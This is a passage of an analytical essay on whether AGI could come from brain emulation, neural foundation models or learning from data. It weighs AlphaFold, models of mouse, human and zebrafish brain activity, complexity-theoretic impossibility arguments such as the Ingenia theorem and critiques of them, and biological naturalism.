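The network produces intermediate shapes, but they don't show how a real protein folds. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 of them for a single prediction and found that they usually improved smoothly. However, all the pieces of the chain start at one point, and the network often separates neighbouring pieces as it moves them, which a real protein could not do. AlphaFold can also predict the shape of a protein that folds only in the presence of haem, the iron-containing group in haemoglobin, without any haem in its input. A simulation of folding would have to include the haem, but AlphaFold can leave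 it out because its training data contained the final shapes of such proteins.

A protein's final shape may be enough for a biologist who wants to know where a drug might bind, but it is less helpful to someone studying why a protein sometimes misfolds. People who want to recover the brain's learning method are more like the person studying misfolding, because they also want to understand a process.

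The contest may even have drawn researchers away from studying how proteins fold. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* notes that methods which learned from known shapes outperformed those that explicitly modelled folding. A contest for predicting brain activity could have the same effect, with the best scores going to models that contain little of what brains do.

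### Models trained on brain recordings

The closest thing to AlphaFold for neurons is probably a foundation model of the mouse visual cortex. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice, mostly while the animals watched videos. They trained the core of their network, which turns a video into visual features, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. Other components account for where the mouse is looking, whether it is running and how wide its pupils are. A final component combines the features to predict each neuron's activity.

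The researchers then froze the core and fitted only the other components to new mice. With the frozen core, they needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to reach a score of 0.65, where 1 is the best score the noise in the neurons allows. Networks trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes. The core had learned only from natural videos, but it also improved predictions for still images, flashing dots and drifting patterns.

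In learning to predict neural activity, the model also learned something about anatomy, although its training data included none. A simple classifier, given only the numbers the model used to describe each neuron's responses, identified which of 11 types the neuron was with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance. That accuracy is still low, and knowing a neuron's type does little to explain how the visual cortex learned to see.

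In people, researchers mostly use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, which Meta trained and tested on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. The training used 452 hours from 25 of them, and the other 695 were used to test whether the model worked for people it hadn't been trained on. TRIBE v2 passes a film or podcast through three existing AI models, one each for video, sound and text, and translates their internal activity into a prediction of the brain's response.

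TRIBE v2 predicted a group's average brain response better than a scan of most individual members did. In the dataset with the clearest scans, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice the figure for the median person. Individual scans are noisy, so outperforming them is less impressive than it sounds. More encouragingly, the team could repeat classic experiments using the model instead of a scanner. When they gave it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, it predicted activity in the regions that neuroscientists already associate with each. Its accuracy was still rising when the team had used all the available data. *RABBiT* (2026) has since outperformed TRIBE v2 at predicting responses to speech when both models received only sound.

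*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models forecast neural activity across almost the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which is transparent enough to image with a microscope. The test uses two hours of recordings from one fish under nine visual conditions. Models received either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity before each half-minute forecast. Most models did better than simple guesses, though there was plenty of room for improvement. With the shorter input, fewer than half of the test runs beat a baseline at the end of the half-minute that simply predicted each neuron's average response to whatever the fish was seeing.

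With the longer input, a model that treated each neuron separately did about as well as models that combined information from different neurons. Because a model can do this well while ignoring the signals between neurons, a good score is poor evidence that it has learned how the circuit works.

AI systems are now writing better entries for this contest. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that an AI-written program beat all the original models except when predicting a single step ahead. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that matched the best human design on that single-step task with 190 times less computing. These results would be a strong reason to expect rapid progress if neuroscience needed only better predictions.

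Another model, Centaur, predicts human choices instead of brain activity. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) made it by training a language model on data from more than 100 psychology experiments. Xiao-Jing Wang notes in *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (2026) that Centaur outperformed specialised psychological models on many of the tasks.

Critics doubt that Centaur chooses the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give one fixed answer. Centaur often continued to predict what people had chosen under the original instructions, while a person would presumably have followed the new order. This suggests that it had learned to predict choices from patterns in the data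 without understanding the task.

### From prediction to mechanism

Tatiana Engel, a computational neuroscientist, told Nautilus that researchers commonly assume that if a model predicts a system's data very well, it works in a similar way to the system. They therefore study the model to learn about the system. Engel questions whether they are justified in doing this.

An experiment with simulated planets shows why she might be right. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues generated tens of millions of orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict them. It predicted future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to give the gravitational forces, the resulting laws of gravity made no sense and varied with the part of the data examined.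 The network had apparently learned a patchwork of rules that worked for the orbits in its training data.

Vafa's team could detect this because they knew the true law. Neuroscientists usually don't know the true mechanism, so Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, studied a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit they knew completely. A language model wrote and improved hundreds of candidate programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the circuit, and the best program was more accurate than standard forecasting methods. But it failed on a kind of visual motion missing from its training data, and it implied the wrong connections between the units. When the researchers also supplied a list of which units were connected, the search found a program that handled the new motion and recovered the strengths of the connections.

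In the same study, the researchers gave the true circuit a record of its past activity but no information about what the fish was seeing. Its predictions were then worse than those of a naive baseline that assumed activity would continue at its recent average. This happened because the true circuit settles to rest without visual input, while the simulated fish was still watching moving stripes. A contest under these conditions would rank the correct mechanism below that baseline.

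These are failures of identifiability, because many different mechanisms fitted the training data. The circuit was tiny, with only 36 units, and it is encouraging that the researchers could fix the problem. But they fixed it by adding information about the wiring, and more accurate forecasting alone would not have helped.

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, argue that neuroscientists often confuse two kinds of reverse engineering. One is copying a substance. Europeans spent centuries trying to make Chinese porcelain, and an attempt counted as a success if the product had the right properties, such as being white and translucent. Formally, the task is to find ingredients *I*′ and a method *m* such that the result, *m*(*I*′), has every relevant property of the target. Bone china meets this standard even though, unlike Chinese porcelain, it contains cattle bones.

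The other kind of reverse engineering copies a computer, as Soviet-bloc engineers did with IBM's System/360. The copy has to perform the same computations as the original. Computers with very different parts can do this, while computers that look similar inside can run different programs. Guest and colleagues therefore object when researchers infer from correlated activity that an artificial network and a brain compute in the same way. This inference treats thinking like porcelain, as something researchers can identify by matching its properties. They argue that anyone who believes the brain is a computer cannot consistently reason this way.

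Their objection is right about correlation on its own, but it goes too far if it rules out using such evidence at all. Someone who thinks the brain is a computer can still treat its activity as a clue to which program it runs. If one theory predicts that a region will respond before an animal makes a choice, and another predicts that it will respond afterwards, recordings can help decide between them. But a high overall correlation does not by itself rule out the alternatives.

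Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick (2025), in *From prediction to understanding*, are more hopeful about foundation models in neuroscience. They accept that the models predict brain activity and behaviour well, and want researchers to go on to connect the computations inside a model with the mechanisms inside a brain. Researchers can examine a model far more easily than a living brain, since they can read every value and repeat any experiment. But their findings may be true only of the model, so they still have to check them in an animal.

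Jain and Lichtman could reply that their definition of understanding already requires much of this. A model that correctly predicted the effects of silencing almost any neuron, or cutting almost any connection, would have to capture much of the brain's causal structure. This is much harder than forecasting undisturbed activity. The results described above from mice, people and real zebrafish all come from undisturbed brains, so they do not show that the models could do it.

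### From predicted activity to ability

People who only want to build AGI may not care whether anyone can understand the model, but they need it to have the brain's abilities. Predicting the brain activity behind an ability is different from having that ability.

TRIBE v2 can predict how a listener's cortex will respond to a question, but it doesn't answer the question. One of its components, a language model, could answer it, but learned to do so from text, before Meta used any brain scans. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe a fundamental limitation of TRIBE v2, which is that it treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model it producing behaviour. The mouse model also covers only passive viewing. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly note that a zebrafish model, which predicts future activity from video of the brain, has no body and doesn't represent how sights become activity or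 how activity becomes movement.

A good reply is that engineers at first trained language models only to predict text, and the models gained abilities because predicting text well often requires working out what it is about. Someone with a good enough predictor of mathematical writing can use it to write mathematics. Similarly, a model that predicted all the activity in a person's brain, including the signals to the muscles of the mouth and hands, could in principle talk and type if engineers connected the predicted signals to a speaker and a keyboard.

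The recordings would have to contain enough information, though, and today's contain far too little. According to *RABBiT*, TRIBE v2 predicts one value per second at each of about 20,000 points on the cortex. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so each point represents about 800,000 of them, and a neuron can fire many times in a second. Two quite different thoughts could easily produce the same values. Text is a much more convenient record of thinking because it omits most of what the brain does and keeps the conclusions.

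There is also very little of this data. At 16 waking hours a day, the 452 hours used to train TRIBE v2 amount to about four weeks of one person's life, and the people in the scanners were mostly watching films or listening to stories. *Why neural foundation models work* also points out that how the brain turns sights into activity, and activity into movement, depends on attention, the state of the body and perhaps a lifetime of experience. Its author suspects that learning all this from recordings will be intractable in practice.

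Short recordings are especially unhelpful for studying learning. ZAPBench covers two hours, and a typical mouse session lasts about one. Much of what people learn takes days or years, so a model could predict a session very well without representing slow changes in the synapses. It would have the same defect as an emulation with frozen weights. Longer recordings would help, and researchers could record animals learning new skills, but the researchers would need to follow the same neurons for weeks.

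Xiao-Jing Wang proposes building abilities in from the start. He wants a model with the brain's wiring and cell types that can also perform many cognitive tasks, and he would measure its intelligence by its combined performance on them. One small network of this kind plays a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning and the player must work out the new one from feedback. When researchers switched off one of the network's three types of inhibitory neuron, its performance fell to chance, which gives experimenters a specific mechanism to look for in an animal. Another network performs 20 simple tasks involving memory, categories and decisions.

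Networks like these at least do the tasks themselves, and researchers can test explanations of how they work by interfering with their parts. But their abilities are basic compared with those of current AI. Because they were trained with standard machine-learning methods, they can suggest how a trained brain sorts cards but don't show how it learned to.

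## The view that cognition cannot be modelled or learned from data

Two arguments accept that cognition is physical but hold that more and better brain recordings would not be enough to reproduce it on a computer. Landgrebe and Smith think that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a brain, so a computer would have nothing adequate to run. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that a program could behave like a person, but argue that finding one from examples would take impossibly long.

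### The missing equations

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish systems whose behaviour explicit equations can describe from what they call complex systems, which include every organism. A complex system takes in energy, evolves and responds differently in different contexts, and no fixed set of variables describes it permanently. Scientists can model such systems partially and for limited purposes, but Landgrebe and Smith think a partial model of a brain would not be intelligent. They point to intoxication and brain disease, which impair thinking by disturbing part of the system.

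The evidence from drugs is weak. A drug disturbs a working brain, which is different from leaving out a part that isn't needed for thinking. Some people live without a cerebellum and can still think.

Landgrebe and Smith have a better answer to Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. They argue that no one can obtain the brain's equations, parameters and starting state, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew them. A full quantum description would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with everything in the surroundings that exchanges energy or information with them.

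Landgrebe and Smith are right that Deutsch's principle supplies none of this. But an emulation wouldn't need a full quantum description. Engineers predict how water flows through a pipe without knowing where any molecule is, and memories survive the random motion of molecules in the brain. The practical question is whether a coarser description, perhaps in terms of neurons, synapses and learning rules, would be enough. Nobody has such a description yet, but Landgrebe and Smith don't prove that it's impossible to find one.

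They also object that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible path, so it could not forecast an open, changing environment. But an AGI wouldn't have to forecast its environment. People can't forecast next year's events either, and they manage by noticing what has changed and adjusting.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The formal part of their case depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one run for long enough gives the same averages as looking across all possible runs at once:

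lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side averages a quantity *X* over time within a single run, and the right side averages it over all runs. Rolling a die is ergodic, since one person who rolls 6,000 times gets an average near 3.5, and so do 6,000 people who roll once each. The chaotic rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) is also ergodic, because nearly every run has the same long-term averages. A marble balanced on a ridge is not ergodic, because it stays in whichever valley it rolls into, and someone who watches it there for years will learn nothing about the other valley.

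Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). The table shows results for players who start with $100.

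| Rounds | Average across all players | Median player | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | $1.5 × 10²³ | almost nothing | about 1 in 7,000 |

The average keeps rising because a few extraordinarily lucky players hold nearly all the money.

To carry this over to machine learning, Landgrebe and Smith look at how engineers train a program *f*. They adjust it to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

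R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here ℓ measures how far the program's answer to *xᵢ* is from the right answer, *yᵢ*. Engineers use this figure to estimate the error on new cases. The estimate comes with a mathematical guarantee only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, with each kind of case as common as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so new cases always come from a different distribution, and a program that did very well in training may fail on them.

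This doesn't follow from non-ergodicity alone. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet its rules never change, and anyone who watched a few dozen rounds could work them out and program the game. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems lack the regularity that makes the gamble easy to describe. That may be true, but then their argument depends on this lack of regularity, which they would have to establish separately.

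A model can also be accurate beyond the data it was built from, even when nothing guarantees that it will be. Newton worked out his law of gravity from falling bodies, the Moon and the planets, and engineers later used it to steer spacecraft to places where nobody had taken any measurements.

Children are a harder test for the argument that general intelligence cannot be learned from a limited sample of a changing world. They acquire it after experiencing only a few homes, one or two languages and a tiny part of that world. Someone born in 1940 could still learn to use a smartphone at 70, although no theorem guaranteed this.

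Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and they agree that brains have it. To defend the argument from non-ergodicity, they would have to say that brains do this in a way nobody can model. But a child generalises by means of a physical mechanism, which evolved through selection in past environments alone. Non-ergodicity gives no reason to think engineers couldn't build another such mechanism, so their case still depends on the missing equations.

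They have a point about current methods. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers trained transformers to add or multiply numbers with many digits. Despite various simplifications, none of the networks handled longer numbers perfectly. In related work, the networks learned statistical shortcuts that were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of input but failed on others. A child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers of any length, given enough paper. An AI system can get round the problem by writing and running a short program, but the networks themselves generalised less well than the child.

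### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues give the engineer far better conditions. Their fictional Dr Ingenia has perfect data on what people do, can use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and knows that a suitable program exists. They call the task AI-by-Learning, and define it with these ingredients:

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of up to *n* bits, so a larger *n* allows more complicated situations.
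- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*.
- *D* is the distribution of situations and human behaviours from which Dr Ingenia draws examples.
- *K* is the greatest length the program can have.

Dr Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin ε(*n*). Dr Ingenia has to produce such a program only with some probability δ(*n*). Both δ and ε may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

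According to the Ingenia theorem, this problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second roughly 40 trillion years.

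The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of bits, each with a yes-or-no answer. The solver must determine whether some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, given that one of these is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a giant sudoku, and a fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists. This belief, P ≠ NP, is unproved, and the theorem assumes a slightly stronger version that also covers methods using random choices.

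Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Give *M* examples from the Perfect-vs-Chance source, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours. Chance is now ½.
3. Test the program that *M* produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats ½, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

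With enough repetitions, this procedure is very likely to be right, and it is fast if *M* is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no fast *M* can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems built in the next few decades can only be "decoys" that look like human minds. They say the same of substantial parts of cognition, such as language, reasoning and problem-solving. They add that engineers could not model these parts one at a time and join them, because that would be a fast way of solving the whole problem.

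### Which distributions the proof needs

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the difficulty is in step 2. A method that learns human behaviour may not work on the puzzle's source, which might be nothing like human behaviour. The proof works only if *M* can learn from every distribution that an efficient program could generate, but human behaviour is a single, highly structured distribution. Chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules of chess.

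Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, although they have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, because the mathematics doesn't refer to people and replacing "human behaviour" with "brightness" changes none of the steps.

The result is unsurprising without that restriction to people. Hirahara and Nanashima note in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that the standard theory of learning makes worst-case demands, requiring a learner to cope with every function in a class and every distribution of examples. Every learning algorithm fails on at least one distribution, according to lecture notes from UBC, and children presumably do too.

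Van Rooij and colleagues assume in their appendix that *M* learns regardless of the distribution. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers it important that the proof covers only distributions an efficient program could generate. But those distributions still include the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the pattern from examples.

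A more promising defence is that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes these hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that the data might also include the steps the person wrote down, which would make learning easier, and that people may only carry out algorithms close to known ones. It also isn't clear why AGI would need to predict somebody's encrypted messages, which other people can't predict either. Van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in a 2026 article for psychologists, which Radboud University publicised, and wrote that the sun would die out before machine learning produced AGI. The article's main text does not address Guerzhoy's objection.

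The bar is also low enough for a trivial program to clear. Suppose one situation in every hundred is a driver approaching a red light. A program that chooses "stop" at red lights and picks at random elsewhere succeeds in 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.95% of situations, which beats the 5% expected by chance. This program is easy to write, but nobody would call it human-like. As long as such simple regularities don't become vanishingly rare in more complicated situations, real human behaviour is an easy case of AI-by-Learning as van Rooij and colleagues define it. They set the bar low to strengthen their theorem, but doing so disconnected the theorem from human-like AI.

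*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from physics. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or Earth was exponentially lucky, and Guerzhoy would rather doubt P ≠ NP than accept that much luck. A less drastic conclusion is that producing such organisms isn't intractable. But evolution didn't learn by imitating human behaviour, so the argument doesn't directly refute a claim about learning from examples.

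### Hard in general, easy in nature

A proof of NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It shows that no method solves every instance of a problem quickly (if P ≠ NP), but there may still be a fast method for the instances people care about.

Protein folding is a good example. One simplified model treats a protein as a string of beads on a three-dimensional grid. Some of the beads repel water, and the best fold puts as many of these as possible next to each other. A string of 100 beads can take more than 10⁶⁰ shapes, and Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard. Yet many natural proteins fold in less than a second, and AlphaFold predicts most of their shapes.

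Natural selection explains much of the difference. A protein that folds too slowly is useless to a cell, so evolution eliminated such sequences. The proteins that remain are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and they fold unusually easily. AlphaFold learned from these, and would presumably do much worse on chains designed to be difficult.

Human cognition may be a similar case, because brains have to learn within a lifetime using slow cells and little energy. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the related point that the problems computer scientists call intractable are generally thought to be at least as hard for people as for computers. It would be strange if children could manage a learning task that was intractable for every machine. However, working out a child's brain by watching the child is a different task from learning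 what the child learns, and it could be much harder. Nobody has shown that it is an easy case, whereas for proteins AlphaFold's success provided the evidence.

Toby Cubitt, Jens Eisert and Michael Wolf proved a result closer to Landgrebe and Smith's complaint in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard* (2012). They considered an experimenter who knows the exact probability that a system will move from any state to any other over a fixed interval, and who wants the equation that governs it from moment to moment. For a classical system, this means finding a table of rates *Q* such that *P* = *e*^*Q*, where *P* is the table of known probabilities and the interval is the unit of time.

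The difficulty is like working out how far a wheel has turned from photographs taken once a second. If the wheel appears to have moved a quarter turn between photographs, it may have made one and a quarter turns, or two and a quarter. A large system can have many hidden rotations of this kind, and only some combinations give physically possible rates. Finding out whether any combination does is NP-hard, even with perfect data.

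This result supports Landgrebe and Smith's position more firmly than ergodicity does, because it applies to physical systems and directly concerns finding their equations. But it is another worst-case result. The hidden turns disappear if the experimenter knows how fast the system can change and takes measurements quickly enough. Neuroscientists can also avoid treating the brain as one enormous table by studying its parts separately, provided that the parts behave in roughly the same way inside the brain. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out their equations by studying a squid's axon on its own.

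### Learning from behaviour and looking inside

Dr Ingenia may use any method, but sees only examples of behaviour. People who want to reverse-engineer a brain can also look inside it, which can make the task far easier. For example, someone who sees only a cipher machine's input and output may have no practical way to predict the next coded message, but can predict every one after opening the machine and copying its key. The Ingenia theorem therefore doesn't apply to whole brain emulation, which starts from a scan of the brain.

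Other results cover researchers who know about a system's inner workings as well as its behaviour. *Intractability in cognitive science* (2025) describes a 2021 paper in which Patricia Rich, van Rooij and colleagues imagine such a researcher, Dr Conjectura, who wants an explanation that fits the evidence and is no longer than a set limit. Rich and colleagues proved that finding such an explanation is also intractable.

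Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, considered an artificial network in which researchers can read and change every connection. They asked whether some group of its neurons, up to a given size, produces the same output on a given input as the whole network. They proved that this question is NP-hard by building networks that encode another hard problem, finding *k* people in a crowd who all know one another. In one of these networks, a circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons can reproduce the output only if such a group of people exists, so finding five mutual acquaintances becomes the problem of finding a circuit of 17 neurons. Approximate versions of the task were also intractable.

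Someone who can see everything inside a network may still not be able to quickly find a short account of how it works. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, suggests that computational complexity may also help explain why neuroscientists have found so few reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour, though poor data could explain much of that.

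These results are a bigger worry for Byrnes, who wants a compact account of how the brain learns, than for people who want to copy a brain, because copying doesn't require finding the smallest circuit or a short explanation. The worry is limited even for Byrnes, since Adolfi and colleagues designed their networks to be difficult, and a brain's learning method may have structure that makes it easier to find.

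### AI's results by late 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture is about how closely a fast method can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. One such problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number, and the proof implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

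Three days later, Landgrebe and Smith published their prediction that machines will be unable to cope with text sequences absent from their training material. The proof is strong evidence against this, at least in mathematics, because nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the training data could not have contained a proof.

Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of benchmarks doesn't apply to a new proof of a famous conjecture, because the proof doesn't depend on a test score. They describe an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce the published solutions from memory. These are good reasons to distrust a test score, but Landgrebe and Smith sensibly add that bad tests don't prove AGI impossible.

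They could answer that mathematics is unusually favourable to machines, because its axioms stay the same and a program can check every step, whereas a conversation or a job keeps changing. The proof does not refute their claim about open-ended environments. Paid work is a closer test of that claim. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. The best AI still fails at most of the projects, and a freelance project is much narrower than years of adapting to a changing world, but the rapid improvement is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier.

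Van Rooij and colleagues claimed that engineers could not reproduce abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving within decades. If that is a claim about how well machines can solve problems, AI's results in mathematics are strong evidence against it. Searching for proofs is itself intractable in the worst case. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin's 1974 proof that this holds even for the arithmetic of real numbers, where a computer can in principle settle every statement. AI systems find proofs anyway, as people do, because they don't need a method that works on every statement. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that the model solved or made progress on 372.

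These results don't refute the theorem's claim, which is about being human-like. A machine can prove things no person has proved and still behave very differently from a person. Centaur apparently behaved unlike a person when it recalled 256 digits. But AGI requires human abilities and not human-like behaviour, so even a repaired proof that machines can't learn to imitate people would not show that they can't do people's work.

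Some widely believed hardness assumptions have also turned out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two of them with a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model. The improvement was tiny, reducing one running time from about *n*² to *n*^1.9992, and both problems were already tractable. The result justifies some humility about unproved limits but gives little reason to expect P = NP.

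These achievements are little evidence about whether anyone can obtain the equations that describe a brain. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture without simulating a mathematician's neurons, so Landgrebe and Smith could be wrong about what machines can do and still be right that nobody will ever model a brain well enough to copy it.

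## The view that cognition depends on living matter

Landgrebe and Smith think nobody will ever have the right equations for a brain. Other critics think a computer running the right equations would still lack something, because it isn't alive. The philosopher John Searle called his version of this view biological naturalism.

These critics reject substrate independence, which grew out of the idea of multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates this idea with pain, which many philosophers think can occur in creatures with very different bodies. If an octopus can be in pain without a human brain, perhaps a machine can be in pain, or reason, without neurons.

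In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person goes on talking normally, and it would be strange if their experience faded while they insisted that nothing had changed. Proponents conclude from this, too, that silicon can support a mind. Much of the recent debate is about whether such chips could exist.

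### Feeling and ability

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, points out that biological naturalists may be claiming either that computers can't match what conscious animals do or that a computer might match it and still feel nothing. Only the first claim, if true, would rule out AGI, because AGI is a matter of ability.

Schwitzgebel thinks such a limit is possible but speculative. If frogs are conscious, for example, people who defend the limit must hold that no ordinary computer will ever be as capable as a frog. Computers are still poor at moving through a complicated world in real time, but they are improving, and he knows of no convincing argument that they can never match a frog.

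Searle's case rests on his Chinese room argument of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that brains produce understanding and consciousness through their particular biology. He accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine.

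Understanding is part of cognition, so Searle's claim is about both cognition and consciousness. But in his thought experiment, the answers are perfect, so the room can do everything a Chinese speaker could do by passing notes, even though the man inside doesn't understand Chinese. An AGI that worked this way could still do a person's job.

### Seth on life and Godfrey-Smith on brain rhythms

The neuroscientist Anil Seth's claim in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* is mainly about consciousness, and he grants that AI is arguably intelligent already. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. It also predicts the state of the body, which helps it keep quantities such as blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and moods come from these bodily predictions, which would explain why they feel good or bad. This regulation extends down to the chemistry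 by which each cell keeps itself alive, so he suspects that only living things can be conscious, though he says he has no knock-down argument for this. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

Seth also suspects that some of cognition isn't computation. He borrows the example of a steam engine's governor from the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam. The governor does this without calculating anything. Seth says a computerised governor would be hopelessly inefficient, but it would still control the engine. The example shows that a mechanism can do a job without computing, but not that a computer can't do the same job.

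Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* also discusses Adrian Thompson's evolved circuits, including the kind of tone detector that Byrnes cites for nearly the opposite purpose. Some of the circuits depended on the temperature of the room, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. Seth takes this as evidence that a function can be inseparable from its material. Thompson's mechanisms were inseparable from theirs, but almost any computer can do the same job of telling two tones apart.

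The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is also mainly concerned with consciousness. He suggests that having a nervous system makes a large difference to whether something feels, and a smaller, more fine-grained difference to its intelligence. *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) focuses on slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain as ions move back and forth through cell membranes. The rhythms affect when neurons spike, and the spikes affect the rhythms. A program can represent all this, but the computer running it would not have such rhythms in its hardware.

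Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes partly from flies. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object, but the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more interesting. A fast rhythm in the flies' brains then synchronised with the smaller object's flicker. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that this shows only an association between rhythms and attention. In people, experimenters have gone further by using an electrical device on the scalp to synchronise a slow rhythm, which improved performance on memory tasks.

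The memory result suggests that rhythms matter for cognition as well as for feeling. But if they help by making distant neurons fire together, a simulation could include that effect, or a program could coordinate its parts in some other way. Godfrey-Smith argues that a machine must physically have the rhythms to have experiences, but he gives no comparable reason to think it must have them to remember.

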